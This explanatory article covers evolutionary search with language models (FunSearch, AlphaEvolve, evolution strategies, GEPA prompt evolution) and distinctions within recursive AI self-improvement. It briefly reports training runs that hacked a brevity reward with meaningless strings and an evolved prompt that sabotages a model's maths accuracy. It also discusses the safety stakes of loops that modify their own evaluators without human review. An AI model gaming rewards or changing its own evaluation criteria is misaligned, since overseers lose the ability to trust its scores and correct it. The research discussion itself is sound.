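# Limits of evolutionary search for AI self-improvement, and the oversight concerns it raises

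## How an evolutionary loop works, and what recursive self-improvement means

Evolutionary search improves something by repeatedly making variants of it, scoring them and building on the better ones. Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed early forms of it in the 1960s and 1970s, at first for numerical and engineering problems. For most of its history, people had to write the rules for varying the designs. Since about 2023, researchers have instead used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make the variants. These models can vary things that random changes would usually break, such as long programs, the written instructions that steer another model, and the code of AI systems.

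That last use concerns people who study AI safety because a loop that writes and tests changes to AI systems does part of AI research without a person at each step. How much the loop can gain depends on what the model can propose, how well the score tracks what people wanted, and how the loop uses its budget. Whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement is a separate question, though people often conflate the two.

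### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse has to pack eight parcels into boxes that hold 10 kg each. The parcels weigh 4, 7, 3, 6, 5, 8, 2 and 5 kg and arrive in that order. The starting program fills one box at a time. When the next parcel doesn't fit, the program closes the box and opens another, and it uses six boxes in total.

Improving this program by evolution requires an evaluator, an automatic test that scores each candidate, or version of the program being tested. Here the evaluator runs the program, checks that no box holds more than 10 kg, and calculates the share of the boxes' capacity that the parcels fill. The starting program packs 40 kg of parcels into six boxes that can hold 60 kg, so it scores 67%.

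| Round | Candidate | Parent | Boxes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fill one box, then open the next | none | 6 | 67% |
| 1 | A: try every open box, oldest first, before opening a new one | Start | 5 | 80% |
| 1 | B: sort the parcels first, heaviest to lightest | Start | 5 | 80% |
| 1 | C: skip the weight check | Start | 1 | rejected |
| 2 | D: like A, but choose the emptiest box with room | A | 6 | 67% |
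| 2 | E: sort the parcels, then try every open box | A and B | 4 | 100% |

The three candidates of round one are mutations, meaning changes to a single parent. A and B each save a box. C puts all 40 kg into one box and the evaluator rejects it, though an evaluator that only counted boxes would have ranked C first. The loop then stores A and B in its archive, the collection of earlier candidates from which it draws new parents. (Older writing speaks of a population, the set of candidates in play at one time. In most of the systems below the archive does that job.)

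In round two, D is a mutated version of A and performs worse. E combines A's box rule with B's sorting, a step called recombination or crossover. E packs the parcels into four full boxes, the fewest any program could use for this list. E's lineage, the chain of parents leading back to the starting program, includes both A and B. Real runs go through thousands or millions of candidates, but they repeat the same cycle of generating, scoring and selecting.

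### Why the archive keeps weaker candidates

A loop that kept only one candidate from round one would have discarded either A or B, each of which supplied half of E. On harder problems the loss is greater, because the search can settle on a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Reaching those may require going through candidates that score worse for several generations.

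Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, proposed a simple remedy, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score and a few features unrelated to quality, which define a grid. For robots, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. Each cell of the grid keeps the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. In every round, the algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the candidate in it, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. If the cell for that height and weight is empty or holds a slower robot, the algorithm stores the copy there. A tall, heavy robot therefore competes only with other tall, heavy robots, and stays available as a parent even when small ones are faster. In Mouret and Clune's preliminary experiments, the method also tended to find a higher-scoring candidate than searches that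 pursued the top score directly.

Another common technique is the island model, which splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange good candidates. The separation keeps one early success from taking over the whole population.

### FunSearch: a language model writes the mutations

Older systems for evolving programs used a hand-made set of permitted mutations. Designing that set required knowledge of the problem, and a set that suited one problem could be useless for another. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, uses a language model to suggest changes instead. A model trained on large amounts of human code has learned common patterns and routines, so its suggestions make sense more often than random ones.

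The user of FunSearch supplies an evaluator and a skeleton program in which one function is open to change. Each prompt shows the model two earlier versions of that function, labeled version 0 and version 1, with the lower-scoring one first. The prompt ends with the header of version 2, and the model writes the body. This step is neither clearly mutation nor clearly recombination, since the model can borrow from both earlier versions or from neither. The system runs the new function, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, and otherwise stores it with its score.

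Parents come from islands. Every four hours FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program of a surviving island. Within an island it groups together the programs that have identical scores on every test input, and draws group *i* with probability

P(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T),

where s(i) is the score of the group, the sum runs over all groups, and T is a number called the temperature. Take two groups with scores of 10 and 9. At T = 1 the better group gets 73% of the draws, and at T = 0.25 it gets 98%. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills with programs and then sets it back to its starting value, so that the search alternates between roaming and concentrating on the leaders.

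Romera-Paredes and colleagues used on the order of a million model samples. One target was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points, each a string of n digits from 0 to 2, with no three points in a line. For n = 8, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found a set of that size. The system also evolved rules for a harder version of the parcel problem, in which each item must be placed before the next one arrives. On the largest of four standard collections, an evolved rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for the usual "best fit" rule. The search had only used lists of the size found in the smallest collection.

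### AlphaEvolve, step by step

Google DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, came later. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. The system uses stronger models with much more information in the prompt, and it needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch needed.

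The user first writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The user also supplies a starting program, which can be crude but must be complete. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. In the example Novikov and colleagues give, the evaluator is outside the marked blocks.

In each round, the system draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration from its database, then builds a prompt containing the programs, their scores, and instructions. Users can add equations, explanations or research papers, and can have the system vary the wording at random to get more varied answers. They can also have the model write part of its own instructions, which then evolve in a separate database. In the printed example, which concerns an image classifier, the prompt includes an earlier program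 with an average score of 0.513, the current one with 0.624, and a request for a new idea. The model replies with a series of search-and-replace edits, each giving the exact lines to find and their replacements. The edits enlarge the network by doubling its blocks from three to six, and replace the procedure that adjusts its weights. The system uses two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large volume of suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

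AlphaEvolve applies the edits and sends the resulting program to the evaluator. Testing one candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of computing, so users can arrange the tests as a cascade, in which only candidates that do well on quick, easy tests go on to slower ones. A separate model call can grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring candidates on several measures often helped even when they cared about only one, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied material to work from.

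The scored program then enters the database, which combines ideas from MAP-Elites and from islands. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, gives program length and code complexity as examples of features for keeping programs apart. Lineages can grow long; AlphaEvolve needed 15 mutations to turn a standard starting program into one that discovers faster ways of multiplying matrices. That work produced a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969.

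For many mathematical problems, the evolved program is itself a search program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this the search mode. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far, and is scored on the best solution it reaches. One slow, compute-heavy call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of possibilities that uses little compute.

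### What the ablations found

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much the part contributed. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, the matrix problem and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. On the matrix problem they tested five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve:

- no evolution, so that the model received the same starting program every time;
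- no problem-specific context in the prompt;
- no evolving of the instructions;
- only one function open to change instead of the whole file;
- a single small model in place of the mixture.

On the kissing number problem, the versions without evolution and without context all did worse than the full system, on average over three runs each.

Only the no-evolution test examines whether evolutionary search itself helps. On these two problems, building on earlier programs worked better than restarting from the same program each time. But three runs on two mathematical tasks with exact scores are weak evidence for a general claim, and restarting is only one of the simpler methods that evolution needs to outperform.

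Later tests complicate the result about model strength. Georgiev and colleagues tested two models on an inequality, comparing 50 runs of a cheap model with 20 runs of one that cost roughly 15 times as much per input token (a short piece of text) and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still the least expensive way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. On a harder geometric problem, it did not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker models' ideas, though poorer on average, added variety.

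### Better products, better systems and better improvers

In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that are meant to improve something, which Georgiev and colleagues call "a new form of recursion". A run produces a better search program for one mathematical problem. It does not improve AlphaEvolve itself, because the language model, the way of building prompts, the selection rule and the evaluator are the same at the end of the run as at the start.

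Surveys from 2026 offer a vocabulary for keeping such cases apart. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word improver for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)],

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback, I is the improver, and k counts versions. What kind of improvement this is depends on what X stands for.

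X may be a product, such as a packing program, a set of spheres, or a piece of chip design. In that case, the loop improves the product but leaves the AI system unchanged. Liu and colleagues call this task-local optimization, and their tables list both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as systems that change only outputs.

X may instead be a lasting part of the AI system, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the harness (the code around a language model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search). If evolution finds a prompt that helps a coding agent solve more tasks, the agent can keep using that prompt on later tasks. Liu and colleagues call this persistent system improvement, and it can happen without any change to the improver that found the prompt.

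In recursive self-improvement, improving an AI system also makes it better at producing the next improvement. In the formula, X now includes the improver, and version k+1 of the improver produces a larger improvement per round than version k did. Suppose the model that wrote candidates A to E receives an evolved harness and then scores higher on a programming test. The new system is a better improver only if it evolves better programs than the old system did from the same starting program and with the same number of attempts. Liu and colleagues ask for this type of comparison, with a common starting system, matched budgets and fresh tasks, and a separate account of the resources used to build the new improver. Higher task scores cannot replace this comparison, because solving a task and judging which change will improve an agent are different skills, and the rules that decide which candidates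 are selected are often outside the agent.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes nearly the same distinctions, separating local improvement, persistent system adaptation and what it calls recursive development. A change counts as recursive development if it modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. This test is easier to meet than that of Liu and colleagues, because a system that rewrites its own improver passes even if the rewrite makes the improver worse.

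Researchers do not always collect the evidence that their claims need. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) separates three questions: whether gains accumulate over rounds, whether they recur in independent runs, and whether they come from a better improver. Of 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison. Reruns of the whole loop are less common, and 22% of studies audit two or more. A single run can mislead badly in this field. FunSearch succeeded in four cap set runs and failed in 136, so someone who saw only one successful run would not know how often the search failed.

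The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the narrow definition, which requires a system to expand its capacity to improve, not just raise its performance on tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term more widely, to any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the resulting systems help further. AlphaEvolve nearly meets this wider definition, since it sped up the training of the Gemini models that write its edits. Novikov and colleagues call these gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. Faster training by itself only delivers the same model sooner. It leads to a better improver only if someone uses the savings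 to train a stronger model and then uses that model in the loop.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) instead classifies systems mainly by whether the evaluator stays fixed. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external test. Open-ended recursive self-improvement means that the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and no fixed outside standard remains. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed are of the bounded kind. Liu and colleagues' comparison of improvers concerns whether gains can build on one another, while the distinction based on the evaluator concerns who controls the standard. A system could become steadily better at improving and still be judged by a test that people wrote and only people can change. Chen and colleagues think the safety stakes are concentrated in loops that run without human review and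 can also modify their own evaluators.

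## Which parts of an AI system are improved by evolution

Researchers have tried evolution on most parts of an AI system that last from one task to the next, including the model's weights, its prompts, the algorithms that train it, and the software and chips it runs on. Some agents also rewrite their own harness. A candidate can be anything from a paragraph of instructions to a list of billions of numbers, and the scores used to compare candidates also vary widely in what they measure and how reliable they are.

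### Weights: evolution strategies

Developers usually adapt a trained language model to a task with reinforcement learning, often using GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. Backpropagation then calculates how to change each weight to make the better answers more likely. It takes a lot of memory and works only if the training goal has a usable gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights help most.

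Evolution strategies (ES), a family of methods that goes back to Rechenberg and Schwefel, need no gradient. In each round, the program makes N copies of the model and adds a small random number to every weight of every copy. Each copy is a candidate. All of them answer the same training questions, and the program then changes the original model by the rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (α / N) Σ Z(i) ε(i).

Here θ is the full list of weights, α sets the size of the step, and ε(i) is the list of random numbers that were scaled down and used to make copy i. Z(i) is the copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. If three copies score 40, 50 and 60, their Z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the update moves toward the best copy and away from the worst, and the middle copy has no effect. The program then discards all the copies and keeps no archive, so the lineage is a single chain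 of averaged models.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to tune every weight in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, with only 30 randomly changed copies per round. Few researchers expected this to work, because 30 random changes seemed far too few to sample a space with billions of dimensions. Earlier studies had used 10,000 or more copies per round for networks with at most a few million weights, and one theoretical analysis had found that the difficulty of searching over weights grows with the square of their number. The main task was Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from given numbers. For example, 950 can be made from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Averaged over seven models, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO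 setups given the same number of training evaluations.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with two small models on four tasks. GRPO won seven of the eight contests, mostly by three or four points. Both of their models also appear in the earlier study, so the Countdown results can go side by side:

| Accuracy on Countdown (%) | ES, Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
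|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The two studies report nearly the same ES results for the Llama model, but GRPO did more than twice as well in the second. Much of ES's 2025 lead therefore seems to come from a weak GRPO baseline, although the two groups may also have measured accuracy differently. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a third comparison, in which a model with 4 billion weights was trained on four separate tasks. After 300 rounds, ES was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. On models of this size the two methods look roughly equal, and which does better depends on the setup.

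### How ES works, and what it damages

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that ES kept improving a model even after the share of copies that outscored the model they came from had fallen to about zero, partway through training. This differs from what the packing example in the previous section would suggest. They explain that random changes in a high-dimensional space, such as one with billions of weights, all have almost the same length. Every copy therefore ends up at about the same distance from a well-tuned model and scores lower by a similar amount. The remaining differences between the copies' scores show which directions are better.

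Two further experiments support this account. Dailey and colleagues tried smaller random changes, which produced some copies better than the parent, but the model improved more slowly. They also tried moving toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the usual size, and this worked less well than the weighted average.

Averaging the changes across copies helps because the useful part of each change points the same way in every copy, while the rest points in random directions and partly cancels. In Dailey and colleagues' simplified model, the useful part of an update has length α and the random part has length α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. ES can still make progress because changing the weights in most directions hardly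 affects performance on the task.

Training a model with evolution strategies (ES) may also affect abilities it isn't being trained on. Abdi and colleagues used ES to train a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The Countdown score leveled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score held steady. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds of ES for each. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO training left it at 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. ES moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. The distance grew almost exactly as a random walk predicts, with its square proportional to α²dT/N, where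 α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies tested in each round. By this formula, stopping earlier or using more copies limits the drift, and Hoy and colleagues found much worse forgetting with 300 rounds per task than with 100.

Another explanation for why random changes help is that good models are common. *Neural Thickets* (2026) proposes that a large pretrained model has many specialist models nearby in weight space, so random changes often find one. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the reported gains but got the same or better results on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights. They added a random bias to the numbers from which the model picks its next word, and found that varied answers, followed by selection and voting, were enough. Their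 result doesn't directly apply to ES, which produces a single improved model, but it weakens the case that improved models are common near the original.

### The cost of larger populations

Running many altered copies of a large model takes a lot of computation, and *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies become slow for anyone who can't run the copies in parallel. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation with a method called EGGROLL, which builds the random change to each table of weights from two much thinner tables so that the copies can share most of their calculations. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster.

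Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch by evolution, with up to 1,048,576 copies per round. It predicted text slightly better than a conventional model trained by backpropagation, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58 (lower is better), but the largest run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison was more favorable to evolution when adapting an existing model. On Countdown, with the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. With EGGROLL, a 14-billion-weight model improved from 13% to 30% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Sarkar and colleagues had no GRPO result for that model because GRPO needed too much memory at that size.

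ES can also train for goals that standard methods can't easily handle. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to reward a model when its answer to a question matches its separate answer to a question about its own knowledge. Standard backpropagation treats the two as unrelated inputs and can't calculate a gradient across them, whereas ES needs only the final score.

### Weights: merging existing models

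Evolution can also combine models that others have already trained. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) evolves recipes that specify how much of each source model to use at every layer, the order in which data passes through layers from different models, or both. A recipe's score is the merged model's performance, and the aim is a model that outperforms each of its sources. The merged model needs no training, so testing a recipe takes much less compute than training a model.

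*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimization produces merges of competitive quality with far fewer tests than evolution. This method uses the results so far to estimate which recipe for merging models is most worth testing next. It saves the most tests when the recipe consists only of mixing amounts, which can vary smoothly.

### Prompts

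GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) evolves prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each candidate is the full set of prompts for a system that calls a language model one or more times. In each round, GEPA picks a parent from its archive, runs it on a few training examples, and collects the model's reasoning and any written feedback from the evaluator, such as compiler errors. A language model uses this record to diagnose errors and rewrite one of the prompts. If the new candidate does better than its parent on the same examples, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the archive.

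The search picks parents from the candidates that score best on at least one validation example, and is more likely to pick those that lead on more examples. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, with validation examples in place of grid cells. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best candidate overall.

One system that Agrawal and colleagues improved answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query. The evolved prompt is a page long and contains general lessons, such as to avoid rephrasing the original question. It also includes the instruction that if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the second should look for the region.

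Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using a model with 8 billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (complete attempts at an example) per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. The average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. The largest gap was 19 points, on the question-answering task, and the smallest was 0.7. GRPO scored higher on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, by 38% to 32%. A detailed prompt can supply missing knowledge about a task's format and pitfalls, which may be less useful in competition mathematics, but one small test set isn't enough to confirm this. In the main comparison, GRPO also trained only a small add-on to the weights, a common way to save money, though Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when it trained all of them.

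Prompts evolved with one model can also improve another. Prompts evolved with the 8-billion-weight model raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Crossover, which merges prompts from different lineages, helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly but made the smaller model perform worse.

The same loop can make a system fail. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and required the prompt to keep the task intact, GEPA found an instruction, padded with trivia about honey and dolphins, that reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder text from the format instruction instead of a number.

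### Training algorithms

A loop can also search for the rules by which models learn. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) searched for better loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes, for training a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. The program gave GPT-4 the earlier formulas and their scores, and GPT-4 wrote a new one in code. The program then used it to train a model with 7 billion weights, and GPT-4 graded that model's conversation on the MT-Bench test. The loop had no separate rule for choosing parents, so it is a simpler relative of FunSearch.

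After about 100 attempts, the top formula scored 7.98 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for DPO, a standard method designed by people. On a different test, AlpacaEval 2.0, the same formula won 10.7% of comparisons with GPT-4, while DPO won 11.2%. Lu and colleagues instead chose the formula that had ranked sixth in the search, which they named DiscoPOP. It blends two known losses in proportions that depend on how strongly the model already favors the preferred answer, and it won 13.2% of comparisons. Its advantage over DPO is modest, since each win rate has a standard error of about one point and they chose DiscoPOP after seeing how the formulas did on the further tests.

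By 2026 the candidates had become larger. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., 2026) used AlphaEvolve to redesign methods for learning games with hidden information, such as poker. One of these methods, counterfactual regret minimization, plays a game against itself many times. In each situation it tracks every action's regret, meaning how much better that action would have done, and shifts toward actions with positive regret. It finally averages its strategies over all rounds. Each candidate consisted of three pieces of code, which added up the regrets, turned them into a strategy, and averaged the strategies. The score was exploitability after 1,000 rounds, meaning how much players could gain on average by switching to their best reply. The program calculated it exactly on four small training games.

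The winning algorithm, VAD-CFR, had lower exploitability than every human-designed algorithm it was compared with on 15 of 18 games, 14 of which the search had never used. It was also cluttered, and Li and colleagues removed its components one at a time to measure the typical effect of each on exploitability. Removing the component that tracks how volatile the regrets are made exploitability about seven times as high on the training games but only 7% higher on the test games, so it mostly helped on the four games used to score candidates. Other components mattered on both sets of games. For example, one leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, and removing it made exploitability on the test games about a hundred times as high.

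The researchers then wrote a shorter algorithm, WOP-CFR, from the three components that had mattered most. Its exploitability is about six times that of VAD-CFR on the training games but 24% lower on the test games. They also simplified a second evolved algorithm, whose blending and scheduling rules had contributed almost nothing even in training, and the simplified version did about 13% better on the test games. The tests that guided these simplifications included the test games, so those games were no longer entirely new. Li and colleagues also report only one evolutionary run, and three families of games appear in both the training and test sets. They recommend using the evolutionary loop to generate proposals for researchers to test and simplify.

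### Infrastructure

AlphaEvolve's most widely quoted results concern the machinery underneath Google's models. Here a candidate is a piece of system code or a circuit description, and the score is usually speed or efficiency. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported these results:

- **Data centers.** An evolved rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines, recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. It had been in use for over a year.
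- **Model training.** A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one of Gemini's kernels (small, heavily used programs that run on the chip) 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.
- **GPU code.** AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel that specialists had already optimized, by up to 32.5%.
- **Chips.** It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a coming generation of Google's AI chips, or TPUs. The change had to pass checks that the circuit still calculated correctly.

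The 1% is small because a kernel accounts for only part of the work in training. The time saved on optimizing kernels may matter as much to engineers, since Novikov and colleagues say the task went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it had found better rules for deciding what to remove from a computer's cache, work that previously took people months. It had cut write amplification, the extra data written for each request, by 20% in Google's Spanner database. It had also suggested ways for compilers to reduce the storage software needs by nearly 9%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality.

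The figures for Google's own infrastructure come only from Google. Outsiders can check AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices by carrying it out, but they have no access to the data centers or to Gemini's training runs. When Google first announced AlphaEvolve, they couldn't run the system either, as Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* pointed out. Google now sells access to it, but the public gets customers' reports through Google. Some of these reports give no numbers. In Google Cloud's announcement, for example, the games company Kuro Games mentions "substantial performance gains" on certain servers. Because Google chose which results to publish, readers can learn little from them about how often AlphaEvolve fails to improve infrastructure code.

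### A score that a machine can compute

A program can score all of these targets without waiting for a person. For example, it can check a Countdown answer with arithmetic and time a kernel with a clock. When the real goal is vaguer, researchers replace it with something they can calculate. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4's grades in place of users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues wanted a model to answer briefly, so they scored the difference in length between its answer and the shortest correct one. Some of their GRPO runs hacked this reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, but their ES runs did not. They attribute this to ES favoring weights that still score well when changed slightly, though they tested it on only one model and one task.

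The loop does not protect abilities that the score leaves out. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks, none of which measured general knowledge, so the scores included no penalty for the updates that eroded that knowledge.

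## Generating candidates: what the language model proposes and repeats

A loop can only select from the candidates its generator proposes, however well it scores them. When a language model writes the candidates, a run's best score doesn't show what the model contributed. A program may have improved because the model found a new method, changed a constant in an old one, or copied an idea from another program in the prompt. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of the whole run.

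### A record of 121 runs

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of such records from 121 runs. The runs used four open-source frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, here applied to code) with five models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles, and the other ten are problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. The runs lasted 100 rounds each and produced 10,672 different programs in total. The dataset keeps every program with its parent, its score and the prompt that led to it. A companion package, EvoReplay, restores the state of a run at any round so that researchers can repeat or change that step.

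The winning programs had short lineages, with a median of six steps back to the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner. Short lineages are weaker evidence of waste than they seem, because random selection would also produce them. If a loop drew each parent at random from all earlier programs, the 100th program would have about five ancestors on average. A branch that died out may also have supplied examples for the prompts that led to the winner. Stronger evidence of waste is that, on the contest problems, the median run found its best program before the halfway point and then continued for another 50 rounds without improving on it.

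To see what the model was changing, the researchers had another language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. When one of them labeled 200 edits without seeing its answers, the two chose exactly the same labels for 74.5%. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers such as a step size and leaves the algorithm alone. Three less common types had the best chance of raising the score:

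| Type of edit | Example | Number of edits | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| External dependency | Import two libraries for numerical optimization | 104 | 3.58 |
| Efficiency | Replace a full sort with a partial one | 464 | 1.61 |
| Architectural change | Replace a scan of many graph sizes with a formula | 1,075 | 1.55 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that an edit of this type raised the score by the odds for all other edits. It doesn't isolate the effect of the edit type, because two thirds of the edits have more than one label. For example, the edit that imported the two libraries also replaced the algorithm. External dependency was the only label on which the model and the human did not agree well.

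Pelleriti and colleagues write that most gains come from a few edit types that are rare in the search, but their figures only partly support this. Hyperparameter tuning is 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits, and 1.27 times as common in the winners' lineages. An edit that introduces a new method is more likely to help than a tuning edit, but tuning still accounts for a good part of the progress.

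### Code that comes back

While reading the runs, the researchers noticed that the model kept restoring lines it had deleted, so they checked every edit for this automatically. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines matched a line the same lineage had already deleted, typically about five rounds before. The pattern appeared with all four frameworks and all five models, and the share grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

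In one run on a geometry problem, for example, the program used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as a "temperature" falls. One edit changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Later edits restored the old value within five rounds, removed it again four rounds later, and restored it again five rounds after that.

The study's summary describes the 30% as exact copies, but its appendix says the figure also includes lines that came back with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies must be lower. Part of the growth is also expected, since a longer run has more deleted lines for a new line to match. Even so, an edit that only restores an old constant uses a call to the model and a test.

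Some of the repetition comes from the harness. On one contest problem, lines that returned with new numbers made up 20% of the changed code when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote its changes as edits, but 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time. With edits, the model can change one number and leave the rest alone. AlphaEvolve normally uses edits too, but we can't tell from a comparison on one problem how much repetition its format causes.

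### Replaying a breakthrough

A breakthrough might be luck, or the prompt might have made it likely. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 breakthroughs and sent each saved prompt to a model ten more times. In the median case, every replay ran and passed the evaluator's checks, none reproduced the original program, and the replays scored 76% as much as the original. They take this to mean that resending a prompt broadly reproduces the gain, but with a different program each time.

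However, the ratio compares the replay's score with the breakthrough's, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain over the parent the replay recovered. If the parent scored 70 and the breakthrough 100, a replay that scores 76 has 76% of the score but only a fifth of the gain. If the parent had scored 80, the same replay would be a step backward. In one published case, the replays reached 96% of the original score, but the researchers label the case "parent-revert", which suggests that the model had mostly gone back to the program it started from. In other cases the replays matched the breakthrough almost exactly, or half of them failed the evaluator. The experiment shows that these prompts reliably lead to working programs, but not how often they would lead to the breakthrough again.

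### The tuning gap

If the model spends so many edits on numbers, an ordinary optimizer might do that part of the work better. To test this, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program p as a structure s, the algorithm itself, with a list of adjustable numbers θ, so that p = s(θ). The tuning ceiling of a structure is the best score it can reach when only the numbers change:

f*(s) = max over θ of f(s(θ)).

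The tuning gap is the difference between the best score of the whole evolutionary run and this ceiling:

Δ(s) = f(evo) − f*(s).

A large positive gap means the run later found something that tuning this structure could not have produced. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning would have done at least as well as the remaining rounds of evolution.

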